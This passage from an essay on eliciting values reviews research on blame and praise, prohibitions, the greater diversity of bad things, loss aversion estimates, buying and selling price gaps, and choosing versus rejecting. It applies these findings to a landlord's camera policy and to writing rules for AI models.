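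The participants were adults waiting at a public transit centre, 92 in the first study and 55 in the second. In the first, they rated blame or praise from 0 to 7. In the second, they used a single scale from −5 (a lot of blame) to +5 (a lot of praise). The table omits the minus signs.

| Average rating | Thinking about it | Wanting to do it | Planning to do it | Rise from thinking to planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
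| Blame, 92 adults | 3.13 | 3.60 | 4.40 | 1.27 |
| Praise, 92 adults | 3.47 | 3.52 | 3.87 | 0.40 |
| Blame, 55 adults | 1.20 | 1.88 | 2.51 | 1.31 |
| Praise, 55 adults | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 0.30 |

Blame rose three to four times as much as praise. Guglielmo and Malle pooled the results and estimated the difference at 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90). An earlier study with 182 students, which compared only thinking with intending, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

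They also tested whether people blame bad acts more than they praise equally good ones, which would be a form of potency. Blame was clearly stronger than praise in the student sample but not among the 92 adults. A final study with 422 people online used sentences that differed only in the verb, such as "Tracy decided to steal from a children's charity" and "Tracy decided to donate to a children's charity". Blame was stronger when each person answered only one kind of question, but not reliably when the questions were mixed. The pooled effect was 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64 that barely excludes zero. The evidence that blame is finer than praise is therefore clearer than the evidence that it is stronger, and the finding about fineness is more useful to anyone writing rules.

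A follow-up with 263 people complicates the idea that people *see* bad things more finely. Guglielmo and Malle asked how likely the person was to go through with the act. Participants thought an act was more likely if the person had planned it than if they had merely thought about it, and the difference was about the same for good and bad acts. They distinguished between the steps in both cases, but gave them more weight when assigning blame than when giving praise.

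One possible reason is that blame is risky. *Which Matters More* (2025), a study of intentions and outcomes, points out that people who blame others wrongly may face resentment or retaliation, so they need good reasons, while mistaken praise seems to carry almost no risk. If this is right, people are precise about bad things partly because they have to justify themselves. Anonymous surveys don't require this, so a pollster who wants precise answers about harm may also have to ask for reasons.

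People also make some fine distinctions when they praise. In a review of research on moral praise, Anderson (2020) notes that people are especially sensitive to the motives behind good deeds, and that even a very generous act earns little praise if it looks self-interested. Anderson suggests that praise is more about whether the person is good than whether the action was. Someone writing rules for an AI assistant could use the distinctions people make about both bad and good conduct. Suppose a user says he has thought about reading his wife's messages, wants to, or is planning to. People asked about harm would probably tell the assistant to treat these three cases differently, while people asked about good conduct might have more to say about whether the assistant should help out of concern for the couple or to keep the user subscribed.

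### "Don't steal" and "be kind"

Guglielmo and Malle gave people acts to judge, but elicitation often begins by asking people to write their own answers. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues asked 89 students at the University of Massachusetts to complete ten lines about how to be moral. Every line began "I should" for some students and "I should not" for the others.

The students who wrote prohibitions filled in more lines than those who wrote prescriptions, with averages of 7.64 and 6.49. Their answers were also more concrete. Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis scored the wording on a scale from 1, for verbs that describe a specific action, to 4, for adjectives. Prohibitions averaged 1.65 and prescriptions 2.56. The most common prohibitions were against lying, hurting others, cheating and stealing. The most common prescriptions were to be honest, help others, be kind or considerate, and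 respect others.

These scores measure grammar as well as precision. "Be honest" counts as abstract because "honest" is an adjective, but it rules out much the same behaviour as "don't lie". "Help others" and "hurt others" got the same score, and neither specifies what to do in a particular case. Still, it is easier to check whether someone has stolen than whether he has been kind. An AI developer could quickly write a test for "don't pass on my address", but to test "respect my privacy" would first have to decide what it covers.

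A longer list of answers isn't necessarily more complete, because each concrete answer covers less than a general one. A student who writes "help others" has included, if only vaguely, feeding the hungry, visiting the sick and carrying a neighbour's shopping. Even a long list of prohibitions would cover only part of that.

Another of their experiments counts against Jonas's claim that people know what they don't want sooner than what they want. Students helped a mouse through a maze on paper, then chose whether to begin each of ten sentences with "should" or "should not". With an ordinary maze, 41% of their sentences were prohibitions. The share rose to 52% when a large owl loomed over the maze, which the researchers took to be a subtle cue of threat. Each group had only about 30 students, and many experiments from that period with similarly subtle cues have failed to replicate, so the owl's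 effect may not be real. But the 41% doesn't depend on the owl, and it suggests that people who are free to choose talk about good conduct at least as readily as bad.

The students also didn't seem to consider prohibitions more important. When 72 of them rated a list of good things to do and a list of bad things to avoid on a nine-point scale, they felt about as strongly that people should do the good things (7.38) as that people should not do the bad ones (7.45), but they treated the good things as slightly more a matter of personal preference (6.52 versus 6.09). That gap was a little larger (6.85 versus 6.17) among 173 students who read specific scenarios, such as whether Mary should give a homeless man $2 or whether Sarah should go further into debt for an expensive television.

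The researchers made both kinds of conduct equally concrete in these scenarios, so vagueness can't explain why people felt freer to skip the good deeds. The subject matter might explain it, because the prescriptions were mostly about generosity and hard work, and the prohibitions about temptation and breaking social norms. The students may have been reacting to charity and debt as much as to "should" and "should not". In any case, a developer who collects prescriptions needs to ask how binding people meant them to be. Someone who writes "the assistant should warn me before I post my address" may mean every time, or only when it is convenient.

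### Good things are alike, bad things differ

For these reasons, answers to harm questions may look more useful for writing rules when taken one at a time, but they are difficult to combine. The psychologists Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argue that good things resemble one another more than bad things do, and that this difference exists in the world before people perceive it.

Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, explains why people might see and describe bad things more finely. Most qualities have one good range with a bad range on either side. A room can be too cold or too hot, and a friend can be stingy or throw money away. Comfortable rooms are therefore fairly alike, while uncomfortable ones can be very different. A landlord can also keep camera footage for too short or too long a time. If he wipes it after an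 hour, nobody can trace a lost parcel, and if he keeps it for years, he has a record of everyone's visitors.

Several kinds of evidence support the asymmetry. In *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016) had people arrange words in space by similarity, and positive words ended up closer together than negative ones. Alves reports seven experiments on how people see others. Participants considered the people they liked more similar to one another than the people they disliked, and also described the people they liked in more similar terms. The finding about descriptions comes closest to elicitation, since it concerns what people say when they describe something good or bad.

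Alves, Koch and Unkelbach also use the asymmetry to explain findings that others attribute to negativity bias. One is that people recognise negative words more accurately in memory tests. Alves traces this to the words' diversity, because it is easier to tell whether you have seen a word before if few others are like it. *Why good is more alike than bad* (Alves, Koch and Unkelbach, 2017) extends this into an alternative to the usual view that bad information has more impact because of how people feel about it. *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* (Unkelbach, Koch and Alves, 2021) adds that bad events are also rarer, and discusses a study by Shin and Niv in which diversity and rarity together explained both negative and positive biases in how people judge others. Koch gave a similar account of why bad information gets attention to *Chicago Booth*, his business school's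 magazine, using the example of visits to the dentist. Most are uneventful and so alike that nobody dwells on them, but a bad one is likely to be unlike any before it.

On this view, people have more words for bad things because there are more kinds of bad things to name. The distinctions between harms would then be real, which would help make answers about harm precise. But a person who names one harm would also describe a smaller share of what can go wrong than a person who names one benefit describes of what can go right.

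The argument works best for qualities that people can have too much or too little of, and is less convincing for things people do because they love them. Rozin and Royzman mention stamp collecting, bottle caps, horse racing and following a sport, and describe such passions as a challenge to negativity bias. People's hobbies vary widely, and so do their ideas of a perfect society. Many people will probably tell a pollster that a good AI assistant is "helpful" and "honest", but their answers may differ as much as their fears if she asks what they would do with the free time it gave them. In interviews about AI, though, people's concerns have been more varied than their hopes.

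### What this does to a list of harms

Suppose footage should be kept for between 3 and 14 days. When asked about harms, one tenant says "don't keep it for months" and another says "don't wipe it before I notice my parcel is gone". The first answer roughly means at most 14 days, and the second means at least 3. Both tenants would be happy with a week, even though one seems to want less surveillance and the other more. People may therefore share a value even when few of their answers to a harm question match.

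Hearing about only one limit is more dangerous. A landlord who knows only that *x* must be at most 14 can obey by deleting everything immediately, and then nobody can trace a parcel. If he had asked about goods, he would have learned, if only vaguely, that there was also a lower limit, because a tenant who says "keep it long enough to be useful but not forever" has mentioned both limits without saying where they are.

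If the camera policy has five such qualities, each with one good range and two bad ones, there are five goods and ten harms. Two tenants who each name a good at random have a 1 in 5 chance of naming the same one, compared with 1 in 10 if they each name a harm. The number of answers the landlord needs to hear every item at least once grows faster than the number of items. For *n* items, he needs an average of *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) answers, which is about 11 for the five goods and 29 for the ten harms.

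Real answers aren't random. All ten tenants in the earlier example named "watching who visits me" because that harm was on everybody's mind. Such agreement makes the list of harms harder to complete. If nine out of ten people always name the same harm, the landlord has to ask ten times as many people to learn as much about the others. There may still be many harms that hardly anyone mentions, so a high level of agreement shouldn't reassure him that he has heard them all.

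Popper's claim that people agree more easily about evils can still hold if it is about recognising evils rather than naming them. A tenant who never thought of lost parcels may agree at once, when a neighbour mentions them, that losing the footage would be bad. So the landlord can ask some tenants to name harms in their own words, then show everyone the full list and ask which they agree are harms. The second step measures agreement much better than counting how many tenants named the same harm. The list will still miss any harm that nobody named, and the landlord can only reduce that risk by continuing to ask until new answers become rare.

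## Loss aversion: how much more a value weighs when it is asked about as a loss

Once the landlord has a list of what his tenants care about, he has to decide how much weight to give each item. That weight depends partly on whether he asked about the item as a gain or a loss. Economists have measured loss aversion more often than any other part of negativity bias, but their estimates of the coefficient λ differ enough to change which of two values ranks first.

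### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made loss aversion a central part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists had usually assumed that people care about the total wealth they end up with. In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a change from a reference point, and a value function turns that change into a subjective value. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the value *v* of a change *x* is:

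*v*(*x*) = *x*^α if *x* is zero or a gain

*v*(*x*) = −λ(−*x*)^β if *x* is a loss

At the reference point, *x* is 0. The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so each further dollar matters less than the one before. The loss aversion coefficient λ multiplies only losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With these numbers, gaining $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 about −129.

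The theory does not specify where the reference point lies. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) point out in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* that it is often the status quo in choices about risk. But a pollster can move it with a few words. For example, a tenant loses privacy when a camera is put up in a hallway that had none, and a tenant who has lived with a camera for years gains privacy when it is taken down. The landlord can describe a hallway without a camera to either tenant as something to keep or something to gain.

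Suppose a tenant values tracing lost parcels at 60 and her visitors' privacy at 40 when her landlord asks about both as gains. These are units of subjective value, so the exponents no longer matter. The landlord then asks how good it would be to gain parcel tracing and how bad it would be to lose her visitors' privacy. If λ is 1.955, the average in the largest meta-analysis, privacy now counts for 40 × 1.955 = 78.2, more than the 60 for parcel tracing. Asking about both as losses would give 117.3 for parcel tracing and 78.2 for privacy, preserving the original order.

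In this example, the two values switch ranks whenever λ is above 60/40, or 1.5. In general, mixed wording can reverse a ranking if the larger value is less than λ times the smaller one. If λ is 1.1, this can happen only when the values are nearly tied, but if λ is 2, the landlord can't trust a mixed ranking unless one value is at least twice the other.

### The dispute over size

Economists have used the figure of 2.25 for decades, but it is based on very little evidence. Tversky and Kahneman got it from 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between imaginary lotteries. They reported only the median, with no measure of how much the students differed.

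Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, averaged 607 estimates from 150 articles. Their mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. That range excludes both the earlier estimate of 2.25 and 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same. In the 2021 working paper on the same data, almost 94% of the estimates were above 1.

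The typical person is probably less loss-averse than this mean suggests. In 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median λ of the same participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people who refuse nearly every bet pull the mean up. Brown and colleagues also checked whether journals had favoured high estimates. Estimates of λ were about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers than in published ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

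Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used a smaller, stricter sample of 17 articles on gambles that mix a gain with a loss, all with raw data they could get. They fitted the same model to each of the 19 datasets and found an average λ of 1.31. *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022) reports that only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

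Zeif and Yechiam think loss aversion depends on how much is at stake. In one of their experiments, 400 people could take or refuse coin tosses with equal gains and losses. When the stake was $10, 63.8% took the bet, which is the opposite of loss aversion. At $20, 49.8% took it, and at $40, 34.5% did. Zeif and Yechiam estimated λ at 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses averaging $100.

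The lowest estimate comes from the same data as one of the highest. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' collection, selecting lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and were presented in no particular order. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that λ for these lotteries was 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

Other researchers have defended loss aversion against such findings. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon tested 266 students in Rotterdam with stakes of around €10 and around €2,000. They found a λ between 1.25 and 1.45, with little difference between small and large stakes. Busch (2024) re-analysed experiments in which people either read the odds or learned them through experience, and found that people gave extra weight to losses in most data sets of both kinds.

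The table applies each estimate to the tenant's two values.

| Estimate | Evidence | λ | Privacy (40) when asked about as a loss | Does it overtake parcels (60)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 25 students | 2.25 | 90 | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates | 1.955 | 78.2 | Yes |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses near $100 | Online experiments | 1.54 | 61.6 | Barely |
| Bleichrodt and L’Haridon | 266 students | 1.25 to 1.45 | 50 to 58 | No |
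| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 19 sets of data | 1.31 | 52.4 | No |
| Zeif and Yechiam, losses near $40 | Online experiment | 1.16 | 46.4 | No |
| Yechiam and Zeif's re-analysis | Equal, unordered bets from Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 | 42.8 | No |

### Why the methods disagree

Much of the disagreement is about a popular way of measuring λ, in which participants go through a list of bets with the same gain and steadily larger losses. For instance, the gain might be $100 in every coin toss, while the loss rises from $10 to $25, $50 and then $100. Someone who accepts a loss of $25 but refuses $50 gets a λ of 100/50, or 2. Someone who refuses all four bets gets a λ of 10.

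Zeif and Yechiam point out that no loss on such a list is larger than the gain, so careless answers look like loss aversion. Random answers would give an average λ above 3. People may also treat the list as a multiple-choice test and take only the best bet. When Zeif and Yechiam shuffled the order of one list, the average λ fell from 1.59 to 1.32. When they also balanced the list, so that it had as many losses above $6 as below it, λ fell to 0.92, and about half the participants accepted an even bet on $6, compared with less than a quarter under the original list.

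Refusing a bet also means doing nothing. Gal, in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that people often have vague preferences and need a motive to act, so they stay put when neither option clearly appeals to them. On this view, people turn down an even bet for the same reason they keep what they already have, and the extra weight of losses is an illusion. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, likewise found that presenting the safe option as the status quo makes people look more loss-averse. The effect was modest in Zeif and Yechiam's balanced list, where average λ (the weight of losses relative to gains) was 1.00 when participants accepted or rejected a bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and "get 0".

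Inertia could also explain part of the gift card results outside the Pittsburgh clothing stores, since shoppers who didn't much care which card they had would have kept the first one.

The critics' evidence has weaknesses too. When Zeif and Yechiam used real money, 68.5% of participants took an even bet to win or lose $6, but the researchers had just given each of them $8. Someone who loses $6 of a windfall may still feel $2 ahead, in which case her reference point isn't where the researchers assumed.

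Bleichrodt and L'Haridon object on theoretical grounds. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, people don't treat a 50% chance as exactly one half, and they may weight it differently for gains and losses. Suppose someone is indifferent to a bet with even chances of winning or losing $10, but gives a decision weight of 0.5 to the chance of winning and 0.4 to the chance of losing. Then 0.5 × 10 = 0.4 × λ × 10, so her loss aversion coefficient, λ, is 1.25 even though she seems to treat gains and losses alike. Someone can therefore accept even bets and still be loss averse. But this can't account for most of the dispute, because the two weights are usually close on average, as Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge.

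Measured loss aversion also depends on the other bets on offer. Walasek and Stewart showed people coin tosses with different ranges of gains and losses, and in some conditions loss aversion disappeared or reversed. They suggest that people judge a sum by comparing it with others they have just seen. A £10 loss is larger than half the losses in a list that runs from £0 to £20, but only a quarter of those in a list that runs to £40. André and De Langhe objected that λ had been calculated from different bets in each condition, and that the differences vanished for the bets all conditions shared. In their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek and Stewart grant this but show that people still accepted the shared bets at very different rates across conditions. If the explanation holds beyond money, a landlord who lists "neighbours see who visits me" beside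 stalking and burglary will make it seem a small harm.

The reply also splits each person's choices at random into two halves and estimates λ from each half. People who ranked in the middle on one half could rank almost anywhere on the other. So λ can be a fair summary of a group's choices and still be a poor measure of any one person's loss aversion.

Other parts of prospect theory have a similar problem. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of the theory's parameters other than λ and found that the method of asking predicted the estimates better than any other feature of a study. This violates procedure invariance, as do the reversed preferences between bets that Slovic described.

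Together, the studies make it likely that losses weigh somewhat more than gains when the stakes matter to people, perhaps 1.2 to 2 times as much. When the stakes are trivial, losses and gains may weigh the same. But almost all of this evidence comes from studies that used money. Of the 185 studies in Brown and colleagues' working paper, 154 used money as the reward, two used health and one used the environment. The paper found no clear difference between money and other rewards, but it included so few studies of other rewards that it could easily have missed a difference. Pollsters would therefore be guessing if they applied any of these figures to privacy or dignity.

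### What people pay and what they demand

Outside the laboratory, economists more often encounter loss aversion as a gap between willingness to pay, the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept, the least she would take to part with it. In the standard demonstration, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to half the students in a Cornell University class. The owners typically asked about twice as much for a mug as the other students offered.

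Prospect theory predicts that people will demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the size of the gap depends on whether they count the money they spend as a loss. Suppose someone would value her privacy at $20 if she weighed gains and losses equally, but she weighs losses twice as heavily (λ = 2). She will demand $40 to give her privacy up. If she treats spending as routine, she will pay $20 to get it, so the ratio of the two prices is 2, or λ. If spending also feels like a loss, she will pay only $10, so the ratio is 4, or λ².

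In 2002, Horowitz and McConnell reviewed the research and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Tunçel and Hammitt reviewed more studies in 2014 and put the typical ratio at a little over three. Both teams found that the ratio varies a great deal with the thing being priced. It is highest for things people don't normally buy, such as clean air, and lower for ordinary goods like mugs.

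For loss aversion alone to produce the sixteenfold gap that Winegar and Sunstein found for data privacy, λ would have to be 4 if people count spending as a loss and 16 if they don't. Even the lower figure is about twice the average estimate, so something else must contribute. A tight budget limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Some people may also have named a high price as a protest against having to buy what they consider a right, and others may have suspected that anyone who offers money for their data plans to misuse it.

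Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between selling and buying prices comes mostly from misconceptions about the task. People who are used to haggling may ask for more than their true price when they sell and offer less when they buy, even when the experiment's rules make this a mistake. Plott and Zeiler therefore explained the pricing procedure in detail, gave participants paid practice and kept their decisions anonymous. Buyers and sellers then valued a mug about equally. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and also found no gap for mugs, but they found one for lottery tickets, even though participants had received the same training. Misconceptions may explain part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

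Zeif and Yechiam's last experiment gives some support to both sides. Their 400 participants asked an average of 4.28 experimental dollars for a lottery ticket but would pay only 2.47, a ratio of 1.73. The same people showed no loss aversion in bets, with an average λ of 0.91, and their choices in the bets explained only 2.9% of the variation in the gap. So a gap between prices isn't good evidence that someone gives losses extra weight. But the ticket offered a 1 in 100 chance of winning 20 experimental dollars, so it was worth 0.20 on average. Both prices were more than ten times that, which suggests that many participants had not understood what they were pricing.

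Trading experience seems to reduce the effect. In a study published in 2003, John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because the collectibles were assigned at random, about half of the people should have accepted. Only about a quarter of ordinary collectors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. Collectors who traded often also swapped more than those who rarely traded.

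### How health economists correct for losses

Health economists use the standard gamble, among other methods, to measure how bad an illness is for the people who have it. The method forces patients to think about an enormous loss. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed a way to adjust their answers.

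A patient with chronic back pain imagines a treatment that will either cure her completely, with probability *p*, or kill her at once. The interviewer varies *p* until she can't decide between the treatment and living with the pain. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, the usual method takes *p* as the value of life with back pain. If she can't decide when the chance of a cure is 90%, the value is 0.9.

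The correction starts from the assumption that the patient takes her present condition as the reference point. Call its unknown value *U*. A cure is then a gain of 1 − *U*, and death is a loss of *U*, which counts λ times. When she can't decide, the two sides balance:

*p*(1 − *U*) = λ(1 − *p*)*U*

Solving this for *U* gives:

*U* = *p* / (*p* + λ(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.9 and λ at 2.25, *U* is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.225), or 0.8. The full correction also accounts for how people distort probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 90% chance of a gain gets a decision weight of about 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss gets about 0.17. Using these weights instead of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers *U* to 0.65.

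Such differences affect which treatments a health service will pay for. Curing the patient's back pain for ten years adds the equivalent of one healthy year if life with the pain is worth 0.9, two if it is worth 0.8 and three and a half if it is worth 0.65. Without a correction, her fear of dying in the gamble makes the pain look milder than it is.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of λ. Without the adjustment for probabilities, a λ of 2.25 gives 0.80, Walasek and colleagues' 1.31 gives 0.87, and the re-analysis with 1.07 gives 0.89. Estimating λ separately for each person doesn't solve this, because individual estimates are very unstable. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, a 2025 study of how many years of life people would trade for better health, found coefficients as high as 25, because some respondents were unwilling to gamble with years of life at all. It therefore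 capped λ at 5, which changed three values when people were thinking about adults and nine when they were thinking about children. The cap also removed an apparent difference in loss aversion between the two cases.

If a language model makes the correction, someone also needs to check the result. Yechiam and Tarabeih had ChatGPT-4o, an older model, accept or reject a series of bets. Its λ was 1.09 with no text, 1.79 when given the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, and 1.04 when given the abstract of the 2025 re-analysis. The model reproduced whatever bias the researchers had reported, even though the papers described it as a bias. However, its instructions were to answer using only the text provided, so it may just have been following them.

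A pollster can often avoid a correction by asking about every value in the same way. In the tenant example, λ cancels out when the landlord asks about both parcels and privacy as losses, but only if λ is about the same for both. If λ were 1.2 for parcels and 2 for privacy, the two would count for 72 and 80, and the order would still change. It is safer to ask about both as gains and then both as losses, and to look more closely at any pair whose order changes.

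### An error or part of what people value

Whether anyone should correct for loss aversion depends on whether it is a mistake. The case that it is one is simplest for small sums. Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that, objectively, losing a few dollars should matter exactly as much as gaining them. Someone with a λ of 1.955 will refuse a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5. If she refuses it 500 times, she gives up $250 on average. Had she accepted every toss, her chance of ending up behind would have been only about 2%.

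A large loss can matter more than an equal gain even if λ is 1, because of what the money can buy. A person who loses her rent money may lose her home, while gaining the same amount may just give her a nicer month. Critics of loss aversion therefore concentrate on small bets, which don't change anyone's circumstances.

Defenders of the extra weight can reply that people care about more than the final outcome. An evicted tenant and a stranger who never lived in the building are both without the flat, but only the tenant had made friends on her floor and chosen a school nearby. Calling the two outcomes the same leaves out the history that makes the tenant's worse. The parents in a health survey who won't gamble with any of a child's years may also mean exactly what they say, in which case a researcher who caps their λ at 5 is treating a moral conviction as an outlier.

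List's results with traders don't show whether weighing losses more heavily is a mistake. The dealers may have learned through practice to stop making one, or they may not get attached to things they bought to sell. If attachment explains the difference between dealers and ordinary collectors, the collectors weren't making a mistake.

The landlord can start by asking where the reference point came from. If he created it by choosing one wording over another, the extra weight comes from his question and he should remove it. If it comes from the tenant's own life, such as a hallway that had no camera when she signed the lease, the extra weight may be part of her values. He can find out by showing her both versions of the question. Some tenants will see that the wording misled them and change their ranking, while others will keep it and explain why. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended their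 formula for cases where no one can go back to the respondents to discuss the inconsistency.

Even a genuine attachment to the status quo can be a poor guide to policy, because it favours whoever acted first. Suppose the landlord put up the camera a year ago without asking anyone. Tenants who like the footage would now lose something if it came down, while tenants who want their privacy back would gain something. With a λ of 1.955, the second group would have to care almost twice as much to outweigh the first. An AI company has the same advantage if it stores users' conversations by default and asks a year later whether they want to give up the features that depend on that storage.

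## Experiments that compare asking what people want with asking what they reject

A landlord who can't tell how much weight to give his tenants' answers can ask them to choose from a set of options instead. He might ask which of two cameras to install or which to reject, which uses of the footage to allow or which to cross off a list, and which concern matters most or least. In experiments comparing these pairs of questions, neither asking what people want nor asking what they reject does better on every measure.

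### Choosing one option or rejecting the other

In the best-known problem from *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir asked 170 American undergraduates to imagine being jurors in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, lots of work travel and minor health problems. Some students had to choose which parent to award custody to, and others had to choose which parent to deny it to.

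Of the students asked to award custody, 64% gave it to Parent B, and of those asked to deny it, 55% denied it to Parent B. Denying one parent leaves the child with the other, so the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they came to 119%. Shafir found similar totals in his other problems and attributed them to a tendency, which he called compatibility, to weigh merits more when choosing and faults more when rejecting.

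The result has not replicated well. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 Americans online in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021). The table shows the percentages who chose and who rejected the option with both more merits and more faults in the seven problems with two options.

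| Problem | Chose / rejected it, 1993 | Total | Chose / rejected it, 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 64 / 55 | 119 | 54.3 / 47.5 | 101.8 |
| Holiday spot | 67 / 48 | 115 | 44.4 / 51.4 | 95.8 |
| College course | 75 / 35 | 110 | 54.5 / 40.6 | 95.1 |
| Lottery, first pair | 75 / 50 | 125 | 81.7 / 31.3 | 113.0 |
| Lottery, second pair | 77 / 40 | 117 | 85.2 / 33.4 | 118.6 |
| Ice cream | 72 / 45 | 117 | 56.4 / 46.9 | 103.3 |
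| Political candidate | 21 / 92 | 113 | 9.3 / 70.9 | 80.2 |

Only the two lottery problems supported Shafir. The political candidate problem showed a clear effect in the opposite direction, as did an eighth problem with three lotteries. The average difference between choosing and rejecting across all eight problems was −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.38 in Shafir's data.

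Chandrashekar and colleagues think an older rival theory, accentuation, explains the pattern better. On this theory, people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when they choose. Choosing therefore widens the lead of the option that is already ahead. In the second lottery problem, 85.2% chose the popular lottery, but only 66.6% kept it when they had to reject one. Only 9.3% voted for the unpopular candidate, but 29.1% kept him when they had to reject one. Ganzach, who had found the opposite of Shafir's pattern in 1995, also prefers this theory in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*.

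Carelessness would produce much the same results. If 24% of the people told to reject an option forgot and picked the one they liked, the share keeping the popular lottery would fall from 85.2% to 0.76 × 85.2 + 0.24 × 14.8, or 68.3%, close to the actual 66.6%. For the candidate, the same assumption gives 28.8%, compared with an actual 29.1%. The estimates are within three percentage points of the actual results in every two-option problem except the college course. Slips are plausible because participants worked through all eight problems in one sitting, stopping after each only to rate how good or bad the options were, but nobody knows whether a quarter of them slipped.

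Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, still defend compatibility, arguing that people no longer see the parents' features as they did in 1993. When they asked people online to rate each feature from −5 to 5, several that Shafir had meant to be neutral, such as average working hours, got quite positive ratings. They wrote a new custody problem in which people now see one parent's features as neutral and the other's as clearly good or bad. Among 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. A second version, with 564 participants, gave a total of 119%.

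Slips can't easily explain the new result. If fewer than half of the people told to reject make the mistake, a 71% majority can shrink towards an even split but can't become a minority. The compatibility effect therefore seems real for some pairs of options. But Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, reply that Shafir and Cheek updated only one of the eight problems, and that the 1993 paper gave no ratings of the features, so nobody can check how much people's views of them have changed. A theory that works only after researchers have tuned the options is of little help to a landlord with two real cameras, because he can't tell in advance which one the wording will favour.

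The same data allow a rough test of agreement. If 85.2% of people choose one lottery and 14.8% the other, two people picked at random give the same answer with a probability of 0.852² + 0.148², or about 75%. Averaged over the seven two-option problems in the 2021 study, this probability is 61% when people choose and 53% when they reject. In Shafir's own data it is 61% and 56%. Popper expected people to agree more readily about what to get rid of. He had evils in mind rather than ice cream and lotteries, but rejecting evidently doesn't create agreement by itself.

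### When every option is bad

Shafir's participants had to answer, but in a real survey many people skip the question, and its form affects who does. In *Rejection-based choices discourage people from opting out of voting*, Su and Shenhav (2026) suggest that people often decline to choose between two bad candidates, even when they have a preference, because looking for the best option doesn't fit a choice between bad ones.

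An earlier version of their paper, *Fewer Voters Opt Out of Decisions to Reject the Worst Candidate*, describes the experiments in detail. In the first, 91 participants gave their position on 13 political issues, such as abortion and gun policy, and rated how much each issue mattered to them. Each participant then saw 100 ballots, each with two invented candidates. The researchers built the candidates from the participant's own answers, so they could predict how much the participant would like each one. One group voted for the better candidate and the other against the worse one. Both groups could skip ballots, which let them finish sooner.

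On the quarter of ballots with the least appealing pairs, people asked to select a candidate skipped 82.8% of the time, while people asked to reject one skipped 27.6%. In a second experiment, with 82 people and a "no vote" option beside the two candidates, the corresponding rates were 86.0% and 25.2%. The pattern reversed when both candidates were appealing. In the second experiment, people skipped 5.5% of the most appealing pairs when selecting and 31.6% when rejecting.

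Rejecting also seems to have made votes somewhat less consistent with people's views. When they voted in the first experiment, selectors picked the candidate closer to their stated views 79.0% of the time, and rejectors turned down the candidate further from theirs 72.7% of the time. But rejectors voted on more of the ballots, 66.7% compared with 59.7% for selectors. Multiplying these figures suggests that the share of all ballots that produced a vote in line with the person's views was nearly the same, at about 47% for selectors and 48% for rejectors. Part of the difference in errors may come from the ballots themselves, since selectors mostly skipped the unpleasant pairs.

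The effect on skipping also appeared outside the laboratory. In May 2024, Su and Shenhav asked 967 Americans who identified as Independents about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the two main candidates for president. When asked whom they would vote for, 32.9% said they were undecided, compared with 19.9% when asked whom they would vote against. A pollster who asks only the positive question will hear less from people who dislike all the options, and whose views may differ from everyone else's.

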